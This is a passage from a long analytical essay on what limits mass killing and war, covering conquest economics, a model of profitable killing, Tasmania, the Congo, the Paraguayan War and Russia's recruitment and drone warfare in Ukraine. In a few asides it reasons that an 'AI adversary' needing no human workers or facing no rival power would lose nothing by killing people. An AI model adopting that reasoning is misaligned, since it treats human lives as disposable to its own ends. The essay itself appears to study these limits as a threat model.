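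This depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. If he thinks he will lose the district after two years, taxing it will bring him only 80, and he gains more by taking everything at once. It also depends on whether the person who decides how people are treated receives the later income. Bülow and the settlers had an interest in the colony's future output, but Trotha had come to win a war and went home in 1905.

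The political scientist Peter Liberman tested whether such arrangements are profitable in modern economies. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), he compared occupations including those of western Europe by Nazi Germany, eastern Europe by the Soviet Union, and the Ruhr by France in 1923. He found that conquerors could extract a great deal from industrial societies if they were ruthless enough, even though factories and skilled workers might seem harder to exploit than mines or farmland because people can strike, hide goods or work slowly. These societies had more wealth to take, and their railways, records and cities helped occupiers control them. Germany took roughly a third of France's output in a typical year of the occupation. The French did much worse in the Ruhr, where the population resisted and France used less force.

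Most people in the occupied societies survived because the occupiers profited from their work. But a conqueror may recognise the value of that work too late. By early 1942, Germany had let about two million Soviet prisoners of war die. It then rounded up millions of foreign workers because its industry was short of labour.

### When killing becomes profitable

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models the opposite situation, in which a group in power gains by killing members of another group. Leaders choose between sharing the country's wealth and fighting over it, and can kill some of their rivals to reduce the number of people with a claim to it. In the model, mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is high, labour is unproductive, society is polarised, and institutions limit how unequally the ruling group can divide that income.

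A simpler example, without fighting, shows the main trade-off. Group A has 60 members and holds power, and group B has 40. The two groups must share the country's oil income in proportion to their numbers. A also taxes each member of B. If A kills all of B, it gets all the oil income but loses the taxes.

| Oil income | Tax from each member of B | A's income if B lives | A's income if A kills B |
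|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 120 + 60 = 180 | 200 |

Leaving aside the cost of killing, A gains from killing members of B whenever oil income per head of the whole population is greater than the tax from each member of B. Killing reduces tax revenue but leaves oil income unchanged. Workers are therefore safer when they are more productive and in greater danger when there is more oil. An AI adversary that needed no human workers would lose no such tax revenue by killing them.

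A's incentive to kill B also depends on how the oil is shared. If A could keep all of it while B lived, A would gain nothing by killing B. A partial move towards fairer sharing can therefore be dangerous if the ruling group is still strong enough to kill those who would benefit.

Esteban and colleagues report that data on countries and on individual ethnic groups confirm the role of oil, gas, diamonds and the other main factors in their model. This supports the theory, but resource-rich countries also have other problems, such as civil wars, that could lead to massacres. The model also assumes that leaders seek material gain, but German forces shot the Jewish prisoners at Majdanek and Poniatowa in November 1943 even though many of them were producing goods for the German war effort.

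### Tasmania and California

Land resembles the oil in this example, because settlers can use it without the people who live there. The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that this makes settler colonies especially dangerous to their original inhabitants. Settlers come to stay, and they mainly want land. They may kill the inhabitants, but they can also expel them, take their children or absorb them through intermarriage.

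Wolfe contrasted the treatment of Native Americans with that of enslaved black Americans. A slave owner became richer when an enslaved woman had children, so American law and custom counted anyone with a black ancestor as black. More Native Americans meant more people with claims to land, so officials tended to count people of mixed descent as no longer fully Native.

Tasmania fits this argument well. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. The colonists had convict labour, and in the 1820s sheep farmers spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds. After years of fighting, the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died, and only 47 were left in 1847. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with seal hunters on other islands. The hunters had often abducted these women, and relied on their skill at catching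 seals and birds.

California is less clear-cut. Its Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in the early 1870s. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but the historian Benjamin Madley has counted at least 9,400 killings by soldiers, militias and settlers, and the state paid for many of the militia expeditions. Yet some Californians wanted Native workers. An 1850 law let whites force Native people to work for them, and ranchers and farmers used thousands. But the gold rush brought in hundreds of thousands of other people, so employers could easily replace Native workers who died.

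German South West Africa does not fit Wolfe's distinction neatly either, because the settlers wanted the Herero's labour as well as their land and cattle. Removing the Herero would have freed the land but left the settlers without those workers.

### The Congo Free State

In the Congo, demand for labour itself caused mass death. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his own possession from 1885 to 1908. His officials and the companies to which he granted territory set each village a quota of wild rubber, which only local people could collect in sufficient quantities. Soldiers held women hostage until the men met the quota, burned villages that failed, and cut off hands to prove they had not wasted cartridges. Men who spent most of the month in the forest could not grow food, and hunger and flight made epidemics worse.

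There was no census before Leopold's rule, so the death toll is even less certain than the Herero toll. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) popularised the estimate that the population fell by about half, or ten million people. Other estimates are much lower, and all of them include deaths from disease and children who were never born.

Olson's reasoning about time helps explain why people who depended on Congolese labour destroyed so much of it. Company agents served for a few years and earned commissions on the rubber they delivered, so they had little reason to care whether workers survived or a village could still produce rubber after their terms ended. Leopold also expected rubber plantations in Asia to bring down the price, and wanted to sell as much as possible before then.

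Even employers who owned their workers did not always have a reason to keep them alive. In the French sugar colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, planters could cheaply replace people they had worked to death. Slave ships landed about 800,000 Africans there, but in 1790 the colony had fewer than 500,000 enslaved people, including those born there.

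## Paraguay, 1864–1870: a war in which the limits failed

Between 1864 and 1870 Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay and lost about half its population. None of its enemies set out to exterminate the Paraguayans, and Paraguay's president proposed talks three and a half years before the war ended. The war ended only when Brazilian soldiers killed him, and by then his army was almost entirely boys and old men.

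### López's fear of encirclement

Paraguay is a landlocked country between Brazil and Argentina, two much larger countries that both claimed parts of its territory. Its leaders had kept it independent mainly by playing the two off against each other. Its trade depended on the Paraná River, which reaches the sea between Argentina and Uruguay.

In the early 1860s the rivals Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate. Argentina's president, Bartolomé Mitre, wanted Brazilian support against provincial leaders who resented rule from Buenos Aires, and both governments backed a rebellion in Uruguay. Francisco Solano López, Paraguay's president since 1862, warned Brazil in August 1864 that he would treat an occupation of Uruguay as a threat to his country's security. Brazil invaded in October. López feared that Brazil and Argentina could now close the river, weaken Paraguay and later partition it. According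 to one of his European advisers, he said that if Paraguay did not fight Brazil now, it would have to do so at "a less convenient time".

He also had reasons to be optimistic. Paraguay had the largest and best-equipped army in the region. Justo José de Urquiza, the most powerful of Argentina's provincial leaders, had reportedly promised to join the Paraguayans if they marched through Argentina to attack Brazil. Weisiger thinks that López would probably have been more cautious without this encouragement, but that optimism alone can't explain his strategy. López easily captured much of the Brazilian province of Mato Grosso and could have held it and waited for Brazil to negotiate. Instead he sent his best troops hundreds of kilometres south towards Uruguay, which has no border with Paraguay, because only a friendly government there would remove the danger of a blockade. He offered no terms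 during this offensive and did not reduce his aims when Urquiza stayed loyal to Mitre.

The offensive failed within a year. Mitre refused to let the Paraguayans cross Argentine territory, so López declared war on Argentina too. By then Brazil had installed its ally in Uruguay's capital. On 1 May 1865 Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay signed a secret treaty to fight until they had overthrown López's government. In it, Brazil and Argentina also accepted each other's claims to Paraguayan land. When Britain published the text in 1866, it seemed to confirm López's fears. His navy lost the battle of Riachuelo in June 1865, and his forward army, cut off far from home, surrendered at Uruguaiana in September.

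### Talks and a siege

The Allies crossed the Paraná into Paraguay in April 1866 and defeated López's army at Tuyutí in May. On 12 September, López met Mitre between the lines at Yataity-Corá to discuss peace. López was willing to consider a range of terms, but the Allies would not reduce their territorial demands and, according to HistoryNet, also wanted him to give up the presidency. The Brazilian general refused to shake López's hand and left before the negotiations began. Emperor Pedro II had ordered his officers the previous November not to meet López or his representatives and to reject any peace proposal.

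Historians disagree about whether López was sincere. *Yataity Corã, Conference of*, an encyclopedia entry, says he wanted either an honourable peace or time to prepare his defences. Weisiger believes López would have accepted a reasonable settlement, because he later discussed specific terms with American and European mediators. But the Allies had reason to be suspicious, and ten days after the meeting they attacked a strongly fortified Paraguayan position at Curupayty.

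According to Whigham's *The Road to Armageddon*, the Brazilian fleet fired about 5,000 shells, but a bluff hid the defenders from its gunners, and only one shell did any real damage. The infantry then advanced through felled trees and swamps into cannon fire. The Allies lost 4,093 men killed or wounded, and the Paraguayans lost 204.

If the Allies had been fighting mainly because they underestimated Paraguay, this defeat should have made them easier to satisfy. Argentina did withdraw most of its troops afterwards, partly to deal with revolts at home. Many Argentines in the provinces felt closer to the Paraguayans than to Buenos Aires, and Ricardo López Jordán, one of Urquiza's followers, told him that they would gladly fight Buenos Aires or Brazil instead. But Mitre had been more willing than Pedro to negotiate, and the withdrawal left most of the fighting to Brazil, whose government refused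 all talks.

The defeat at Curupayty stopped the Allied advance for almost a year while they brought up reinforcements, but this limit of capacity was temporary. The Brazilian navy controlled the rivers and could use them to move men and supplies, so a long campaign did not wear down the Allies as it had worn down Napoleon. Brazil also found more soldiers by freeing slaves who agreed to fight. The Allies took the river fortress of Humaitá in 1868 and occupied Asunción, the Paraguayan capital, in January 1869. López escaped and formed another army. The Brazilians pursued him for more than a year and killed him at Cerro Corá, in the north-east, on 1 March 1870.

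### Two kinds of commitment problem

Weisiger uses Paraguay to distinguish between two reasons a government might not trust an enemy to keep a settlement. One is a situational commitment problem, in which the government worries about what the enemy will be able to do once power has shifted. López had this problem in 1864. A change in the balance of power, such as a friendly government in Uruguay, could have solved it without a change of government in Brazil.

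In a dispositional commitment problem, the kind that leads to demands for unconditional surrender, a government believes that its enemy is aggressive by nature and undeterred by the losses war brings. The government will feel safe only when the enemy has new leaders, and perhaps a different kind of society.

The example of A and B shows why this belief is so damaging. Suppose they agree to give A 0.70 of the prize when its chance of winning a war is 0.7. If A's losses from fighting would be worth 0.10 of the prize, it has no reason to attack until its chance of winning rises above 0.8. If A doesn't care about those losses, it will attack as soon as its chance rises even slightly above 0.7. B would then have to stay at full strength indefinitely, because any weakness could start another war.

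Weisiger argues that the Brazilians concluded López was a tyrant bent on conquest because they had no intention of annexing Paraguay, and so took his talk of self-defence for an excuse. Argentina's leaders did want to absorb Paraguay. Their foreign minister told a British diplomat that he hoped to live to see Bolivia, Paraguay, Uruguay and Argentina in one confederation. Argentina's leaders could therefore understand why López had attacked, and they treated him as an ordinary politician.

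Brazilian opinion before and after the war supports this account. Few Brazilians had heard of López before he attacked, and in 1859 he had been widely praised for helping settle a conflict between Mitre and Urquiza. Most Brazilian hostility towards Paraguay disappeared once López and his senior colleagues were gone.

Other explanations for Pedro's refusal to negotiate are less convincing. Brazil could hardly have expected an easy victory after Curupayty, and it had no reason to think that Paraguay would grow stronger. The war did not help Pedro at home either. It gave the Brazilian army political influence, which the army often used against him, according to Whigham's *The Paraguayan War*. The army overthrew him in 1889.

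Even so, a comparison between two governments can't settle the matter. Argentina had signed the same treaty to overthrow López, and the revolts at home gave Mitre another reason to want peace. Whigham also reports that Pedro regarded the occupation of Mato Grosso as a personal affront. A ruler who felt insulted might have refused to deal with López whatever he expected López to do later, and he too might have relented once López was dead.

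The demand for López's removal also gave him a reason to gamble for resurrection, as Goemans thinks Germany's leaders did in 1917, because he would lose power even in a moderate defeat. Most other Paraguayans had far more to lose from fighting on.

### Why Paraguayans kept fighting

In Russia in 1917, soldiers and generals brought down a ruler who was losing a war. Nothing similar happened in Paraguay, partly because many Paraguayans believed that they were fighting for their country's survival. Whigham considers their devotion genuine. He cites an Argentine newspaper's complaint that Paraguayan prisoners, whom the Allies had treated as comrades, slipped back across the river as soon as they saw the Paraguayan shore. *Silva Paranhos and the Origins of Paraguay Post-Lopez (1869)* notes that many Paraguayans remained loyal to López even in 1869, after Asunción had fallen.

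López also made dissent extremely dangerous. From early 1866 his army often executed soldiers for grumbling or defeatism. In 1868 he became convinced that members of the elite were plotting against him, and tribunals at his camp at San Fernando condemned hundreds of people. He executed the bishop, Manuel Antonio Palacios, that year, though Palacios had given 100 pesos to the war fund in 1865. The purge killed many of the people who might have replaced López or made peace without him.

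Hunger weakened the country but did not force the government to stop fighting. Caballero Campos (2026), in *No economizar ningún sacrificio*, shows how the army took soldiers and food from the same households. In May 1865 the government told local officials to list all males aged 14 to 60 who could serve, and in October 1866 it freed slaves so that they could enlist. Women, children and old people had to feed the army as well as themselves. Their ploughs had wooden points, and the army had requisitioned many of the horses. In July 1866 the vice-president ordered officials to make people sow on any day, in any season, and even on moonlit nights.

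Drought had already ruined much of that year's planting. In April an official in the town of Piribebuy reported that two downpours had not even settled the dust. In the ten towns that Caballero Campos studied, the area under cultivation had fallen by more than a third by 1868, to 101,811 planted rows. These records cover only what people sowed, so the losses at harvest may have been much larger.

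Smallpox and cholera spread among people who were already short of food. López had ordered civilians to leave the districts in the path of the invasion, and many refugees gathered in places such as Luque, near Asunción. Nobody kept records that would let historians count the deaths from battle, hunger and disease separately.

### How many people Paraguay lost

Estimates of Paraguay's population loss range from 8.7% to 69%. No census records the population just before the war, and historians disagree about how reliable the postwar counts are.

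The highest estimate comes from *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone* (Whigham and Potthast, 1999), which presented a previously unknown census from 1870 that a Paraguayan army officer had found in the defence ministry's archive. The census returns, together with separate figures for Asunción and the town of Pilar, add up to 116,351 people. Whigham and Potthast added 25,000 to 50,000 for missing districts, for a postwar population of 141,351 to 166,351.

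They estimated the prewar population from an 1846 census, in which an earlier historian had counted 238,862 people. They added about 45,000 to 54,000 for missing parishes and for Indians missing from the surviving lists. Assuming growth of 1.75 to 2.5% a year, they calculated a population of 388,511 to 456,979 in 1864, and settled on 420,000 to 450,000. They therefore put the loss at 60 to 69% of the prewar population.

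In 1988, the historian Vera Blinn Reber had estimated the loss at only 8.7 to 18.5%. She put the prewar population at about 290,000 to 320,000, based on lists of some 53,000 households and an assumed five and a half to six people in each. For the postwar population, she worked back from the 1899 census, assuming growth of about 2% a year since the war, and got 261,069 to 292,514 people in 1870.

Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations about "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, accepted Whigham and Potthast's prewar population figures but preferred a postwar figure of 221,079, reportedly from a census held on 1 January 1873. He estimated that Paraguay lost 43 to 52% of its population.

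Combining the midpoints of these estimates shows how much each assumption matters.

| Population after the war | Loss if 305,000 people before (Reber) | Loss if 435,000 people before (Whigham and Potthast) |
|---|---|---|
| 154,000 (Whigham and Potthast) | 50% | 65% |
| 221,000 (Kleinpenning) | 28% | 49% |
| 277,000 (Reber) | 9% | 36% |

The estimated population loss depends more on the postwar figure than on the prewar one. Replacing Reber's postwar figure with Whigham and Potthast's raises the estimate by 29 to 41 percentage points, while replacing the prewar figure raises it by 15 to 27.

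Replying to Whigham and Potthast in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, Reber (2002) objected that the 1870 census had complete returns from only 30 of 95 districts, and that refugees might have moved to remote districts it missed. Whigham and Potthast (2002) answered in *Refining the Numbers* that some of the missing districts were temporary camps or ranches, and that others had merged with places the census covered. They added that even in the 1880s, three quarters of Paraguayans lived between Asunción and the town of Villarrica, where the returns were fairly complete. They conceded that Kleinpenning had a strong case that the census undercounted children.

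They also doubted that the 1873 census took place. They found no mention of it in Paraguayan newspapers, and Kleinpenning's evidence came from a German reference work that relied on a consul's report. Kleinpenning also quotes a traveller who asked local officials about population and never heard of such a census. But the age structure reported for 1873 closely matches that in the 1870 returns, with children making up 39% of the population in one and 38% in the other.

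The best argument against the highest estimates of Paraguay's losses is the population growth they imply. The 1899 census, completed in Asunción in 1900, found about 490,000 people. To reach that number from even 166,351 people in 1870, the population would have had to grow by about 3.7% a year for three decades, without large-scale immigration. Brazil's grew by about 2% a year over the same period.

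Whigham and Potthast replied that birth rates must have been unusually high, since women greatly outnumbered men and a foreign army was occupying the country. Their census partly supports this, because women between about 12 and 50 made up 38% of the people whose age and sex it recorded. That could have raised the birth rate for some years, but probably not enough to sustain such growth until 1900. They also rejected the 1886 census because officials had raised its total by more than a third, but they did not explain the 1899 result.

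Reber's low estimate is hard to reconcile with the reported 1873 census, which lists 152,826 women and girls but only 68,253 men and boys. Whigham and Potthast think there were about 90 males for every 100 females before the war. At that ratio, about 69,000 males were missing in 1873 even if no women or girls had died. The missing males alone would be more than a fifth of Reber's estimate of the prewar population.

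More recent work has not settled the dispute. Prado (2022), in *Revisão, e algumas contribuições, ao debate da demografia paraguaia*, combines a prewar population of about 450,000 with Reber's lower postwar figure of 261,000, for a loss of 42%. He relies mainly on growth rates, and some are too high because he spreads the growth between 1870 and 1886 over 14 years instead of 16. The 1870 figures remain implausible after correcting this, since even the higher one would need growth of more than 4% a year to reach the revised 1886 total.

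Economists still use the higher estimates. CEPR, an economics research network, cites a loss of about 60% and a postwar ratio of 0.3 men per woman, compared with 0.7 in a study of the First World War. *Country of Women?*, by Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues, reports that up to 70% of the male population died and finds that places with fewer men after the war still have more households headed by women.

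A loss of 40 to 50% fits the evidence best, although 60% remains possible if births recovered unusually fast. These are net losses, so they include people who had fled or were prisoners abroad, but births during the war offset some of the deaths.

### What stopped the destruction

The Brazilians wanted to remove López, and they stopped fighting when he was dead. Pedro had insisted that the war was not over while López remained in Paraguay, so it might also have ended if López had gone into exile. By the time he died, the Allies had set up a provisional government in Asunción. That government wanted to feed the population, and it held the 1870 census mainly to find out how much food people had planted.

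Rivalry between Brazil and Argentina preserved Paraguay as a state. Brazil did not want Argentina to absorb Paraguay and become a stronger competitor, so it insisted on Paraguayan independence when the Allies negotiated their treaty. After the war it made a separate peace, took the fairly limited territory it had claimed, and helped Paraguay resist Argentina's demands. This limit came from self-interest and depended on a rivalry between two powerful states, so a single AI adversary would not face it.

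López was right that Paraguay's independence depended on the rivalry between Brazil and Argentina, but wrong to think the rivalry had ended. It protected the Paraguayan people much less than it protected the country's independence, because most of the deaths occurred while Brazil and Argentina were still allies. Brazilian troops stayed in Paraguay until 1876, and the last Argentine troops left in 1878.

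## Russia and Ukraine since 2022: money and machines in place of willing soldiers

While López kept his army going by conscripting boys and old men, Russia has mostly paid volunteers to fight in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine also now use machines for much of what infantry used to do. The war shows what happens to the limits that soldiers' consent places on a war when a government can pay people to fight or partly replace them with machines.

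Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, failed to take Kyiv, and holds roughly a fifth of Ukraine. On 10 and 11 November 2026, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met American mediators in Abu Dhabi for their first peace talks in nine months (Rouhana, 2026, *Russia and Ukraine say some progress made at talks*). They agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026) reports no progress on a ceasefire, territory or long-term security guarantees. On 7 December the Kremlin said no further round was planned before the new year, though its spokesman thought it was too early to call the process stalled.

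### Russia's losses and the price of a recruit

Russia does not publish its losses. In the autumn of 2026, two hacker groups copied nearly all Russian death registrations since 2021 from the state statistics agency, Rosstat, and gave them to journalists. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how the Russian news sites Mediazona and Meduza cleaned the data and checked it against a list of named soldiers, the national probate register and court rulings. By the end of September 2026, officials had registered the deaths of at least 490,000 soldiers killed in the war.

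The two sites put the full toll at about 700,000, a figure that corrects for the many dead still listed as missing. It is less certain because it depends on a statistical model of how long registration takes. But the correction is necessary because late registrations have become much more common since 2024, as Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) explains.

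Russia replaces these men mainly by paying others to sign contracts. The figures below come from the economist Janis Kluge's *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (2026), which estimates recruitment from the budgets of Russian regions. The regions pay most of the signing bonus.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed, January–November | 371,000 | 327,000 | −12% |
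| Contracts signed in November | 36,300 | 30,200 | −17% |
| Average regional bonus on 1 December (rubles) | 1.28 million | 1.68 million | +31% |
| Spending by about 40 regions to 1 December (rubles) | 221 billion | 283 billion | +28% |

The average regional bonus is worth about $20,200, well over a year's pay for most Russians. Kluge expects the total cost of recruitment in 2026, including federal and municipal bonuses and recruiters' fees, to exceed a trillion rubles. If Russia signs up another 30,000 men in December, the cost per recruit will be at least 2.8 million rubles, or about $34,000. The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calculated in 2024 that the family of a 35-year-old killed after a year at the front would receive about 14.5 million rubles, which in many regions was more than he could have expected to earn by the age of 60.

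Russia is therefore paying more for fewer men, which suggests that it has already hired many of those willing to enlist for less. In November the finance ministry of Bashkortostan, a region in the Urals, proposed cutting its recruitment budget, saying that fewer people were signing up, though some other regions may have filled their quotas or run short of money. On 4 December the Defence Ministry proposed raising the federal bonus from 400,000 to 600,000 rubles and withdrew the plan within hours, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026).

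A signed army contract is not always good evidence that a man is willing to fight. Private recruiters look for debtors, addicts and bankrupts, as Lukina and Astashin (2026) report in *Hunting for cannon fodder*. The city of Nizhny Tagil paid recruiters 400,000 rubles for each person who signed. A prosecutor there said that criminal groups, including police officers and draft office staff, were trying to get this money (Meduza, *Russia’s regions keep raising and slashing bonuses for signing up to fight*, 2026). City officials defended the payments, which they said helped them meet their targets.

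Recruitment may no longer cover Russia's losses. *Russian Military Recruitment Plummets 10% in August Despite Record Payouts*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, cites Western intelligence that Russian casualties exceed recruitment by 6,000 a month. Casualties include wounded men who later return to duty, so the army is not necessarily shrinking that fast.

The Russian government could conscript more men but has been reluctant to. When President Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country, and his approval rating in polls by the independent Levada Center fell from 83% to 77% in a month. He has not ordered another large call-up. Paying volunteers lets most Russian families stay out of the war, so the government avoids testing how many men would refuse to fight.

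### Ukraine's missing soldiers

Ukraine has relied on conscription, and many men have avoided it. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, he told parliament that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million men were wanted for avoiding service (RNZ, *Ukraine reveals 200,000 soldiers gone AWOL and 2 million dodging draft*, 2026). A year earlier, President Volodymyr Zelensky had put the army's strength at 880,000, so the absent soldiers were equivalent to more than a fifth of the force.

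Ukraine's absent soldiers have mostly left one at a time. Unlike Russian units in 1917, Ukrainian units have not voted against attacks or gone home together, and the front has held. Like the French mutineers, Ukrainians are defending their own country against an invader. An absent soldier may object to serving indefinitely rather than to the war, since conscripts had no discharge date for most of the war.

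The government has responded much as Pétain did, with both prosecutions and concessions. It now offers infantry contracts of 6 to 14 months, with a guaranteed right to leave at the end even if martial law is still in force. An army spokesman said that more soldiers returned from unauthorised absence in August 2026 than left (Shevchuk, *У серпні із СЗЧ повернулося більше військових, ніж залишили частини*, 2026). He gave no totals, and the army had an interest in reporting success. According to *Ukraine's mobilisation crisis* (2026), by the Polish think tank OSW, persuading men who have never registered to come forward is a harder problem.

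### War weariness in the polls

In 2022, Gallup found that 73% of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory and 22% wanted to negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. By July 2025 the figures had almost reversed, with 24% for fighting on and 69% for negotiating. But people who want negotiations may still reject Russia's terms. In January 2026 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology asked Ukrainians about giving Russia all of the Donbas, an industrial region in the east, in return for Western security guarantees. About half rejected the idea outright, and 40% said they would accept it.

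A Levada poll in August 2025 found that 66% of Russians wanted peace talks and only 27% wanted to continue fighting, yet 78% supported the actions of the armed forces. Russians can go to prison for criticising the army, so some probably hid their views. Others may want the war to end but be willing to leave the decision to Putin. Research on the Korean and Vietnam wars linked falling American support to casualties and fading hopes of victory, but American voters could eventually replace their government. Russian voters have no realistic way to do so, and Ukraine has postponed elections under martial law.

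### What drones and ground robots do

The most common weapon at the front is a small quadcopter that carries a camera and an explosive charge and costs a few hundred dollars. Its pilot sits several kilometres behind the line, watches the video through goggles and flies the drone into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. Many trail a fibre-optic cable thinner than fishing line that carries the signal, so radio jamming does not affect them.

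In early 2025 the Ukrainian member of parliament Roman Kostenko told the *New York Times* that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the damage to Russian vehicles and other equipment. Both figures are approximate, and some drone strikes succeed partly because artillery has forced troops to take cover or move. But drones have clearly allowed Ukraine to hold long stretches of front with very few infantry, which has partly made up for the men who would not serve.

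Ground robots mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded along roads where drones would kill a driver. Some also lay mines or carry machine guns. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade reported that it had taken a position and several prisoners in the same region without sending infantry forward.

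These attacks are still rare, and most of what is known about them comes from the units that carried them out. Holding ground is harder to automate than attacking it. The same brigade said that a robot with a heavy machine gun had defended one position for 45 days, but soldiers had to service and reload it about every two days.

### Surrendering to a machine

Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an unarmed American drone in 1991 because they had learned that naval gunfire usually followed it. Ukraine now has a procedure for surrendering to drones. A Russian soldier contacts a Ukrainian government hotline called "I Want to Live" and agrees on a time and place. A drone meets him there, he shows that he is unarmed, and he follows it to Ukrainian troops. If the drone's battery runs low, he waits for it to come back. The troops then search him and take him prisoner.

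Other surrenders are improvised. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin gestured for mercy to the drones attacking his trench. The Ukrainian operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he reached their lines while his own side fired at him. In the July 2025 attack, according to the brigade, one robot blew up at the entrance to a Russian dugout. When a second approached, the men inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and a drone led them away.

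In each case a person watching the video decided to spare them. The operator had less reason to fear a trick than an American marine on Okinawa did, because a hidden grenade could at worst destroy a machine. Ukraine also has a strong incentive to take Russian prisoners, since it can exchange them for captured Ukrainians.

The arrangement fails if the soldier's own side shoots him, if he can't cross a minefield, or if nobody can reach him to take him prisoner. It often fails because of the attack drone itself, which typically has a few minutes of battery left when it finds a target, may lose its video signal near the ground, and is not built to return. Its pilot may not see the soldier's gesture of surrender, or may see it and attack anyway. International law forbids attacking someone who has clearly shown that he wants to surrender, but lawyers disagree about what an operator must do when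 no troops are near enough to capture him.

Distance does not make operators merciful either. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone units had repeatedly hunted civilians in and around Kherson, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see who they were attacking, and the army still found enough people to fly the drones.

### Do drones make force more popular?

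If casualties turn voters against a war, weapons that spare soldiers should make force easier to support. The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They asked Americans whether they would support a possible military operation, and randomly varied the description each person read. The United States used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and the aim differed too, such as killing terrorists or protecting civilians. Because the versions were assigned at random, differences in support between the groups should come from the wording and not from the readers' politics.

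People were more willing to support drone strikes than attacks by ground troops. Drones had a much smaller advantage over piloted aircraft, and the operation's purpose also affected support. This suggests that the public responds to the risk to its own soldiers, which American air power had already greatly reduced before armed drones existed.

The experiments are less informative about Ukraine because their participants judged a short, distant operation against an enemy that could not retaliate with drones. Russia and Ukraine have lost hundreds of thousands of soldiers despite their many drones, because each side uses drones to kill the other's infantry. Drones reduce a country's losses only if it can withdraw its soldiers from the range of enemy drones, and neither army can yet hold or take much ground without them.

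### Factories, pilots and suppliers

Machines also need people to build, supply and operate them. Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy some 4.5 million in 2025. Ukraine and Russia both depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries, magnets and fibre-optic cable. Russia has recruited teenage students and young African women to assemble long-range attack drones at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. Some of the women said recruiters had misled them about the work.

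Skilled drone pilots are scarce enough to be worth targeting, and a Russian drone organisation, Rubicon, has specialised in finding and killing Ukrainian ones. Pilots can manage with less skill if software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres after they have chosen a target. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The same number of pilots could then destroy several times as many targets, but each drone would need a suitable chip, and these chips are nearly always foreign.

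Foreign suppliers can have more leverage than any group of soldiers. Both armies sent drone video and orders over Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. An outage in July 2025 cut Ukrainian communications along the whole front for about two and a half hours. In February 2026 SpaceX blocked terminals that Russian units were using without authorisation, and the units had to find slower substitutes.

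Machines have changed which people the war depends on, but it still depends on people. An infantryman has an urgent reason to refuse an attack because he may die in it, while a worker who winds motors in a Chinese factory has no such reason and may not know where the motors go. Supply is more likely to stop because a government or company decides to stop it, or because the money runs out, than because thousands of workers refuse. The need for consent now limits the war less than it did, and capacity and suppliers' interests limit it more.

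### Obstacles to a settlement

| Issue | Russia's stated position | Ukraine's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Ukraine must hand over the rest of the Donbas | It will not surrender land it still holds |
| Ceasefire | A lasting peace must come first, not a temporary truce | A ceasefire should come first |
| Security | A new European order that limits NATO's influence | Guarantees that allies will help if Russia attacks again |

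Russia's main territorial demand is now the part of Donetsk Oblast that Ukraine still controls, according to Zoria's *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On the second day of the talks, the Russian delegation refused to discuss territory or a ceasefire, according to Ukrainian sources cited in Meduza's *Russia refused to discuss ceasefire or territorial issues* (2026). The delegation's leader, Vladimir Medinsky, wanted to talk about European security and called for "a new Yalta and Potsdam", the 1945 conferences where the victorious powers settled Europe's future. Gozzi's *Russia-Ukraine talks turn to post-war security but end without breakthrough* (2026) also quotes a Ukrainian negotiator who called the round one of the hardest but saw "good momentum".

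After almost five years of fighting, the two sides know a great deal about each other's strength, but they can still disagree about the future, including how long Russia can afford to pay its recruits and how long Ukraine's allies will pay for its weapons. Russia may expect to take Donetsk by force if it waits, and Ukraine may expect Russia to run short of men first.

The American mediators identified a lack of trust, and the territorial dispute makes that worse. The part of Donetsk that Ukraine holds includes the fortified cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk. Giving them up would make it easier for Russia to attack again, which is the problem Powell described with the Golan Heights. Ukrainians also remember that Russia promised to respect their country's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil. Russia says that Ukraine would use a truce to rearm.

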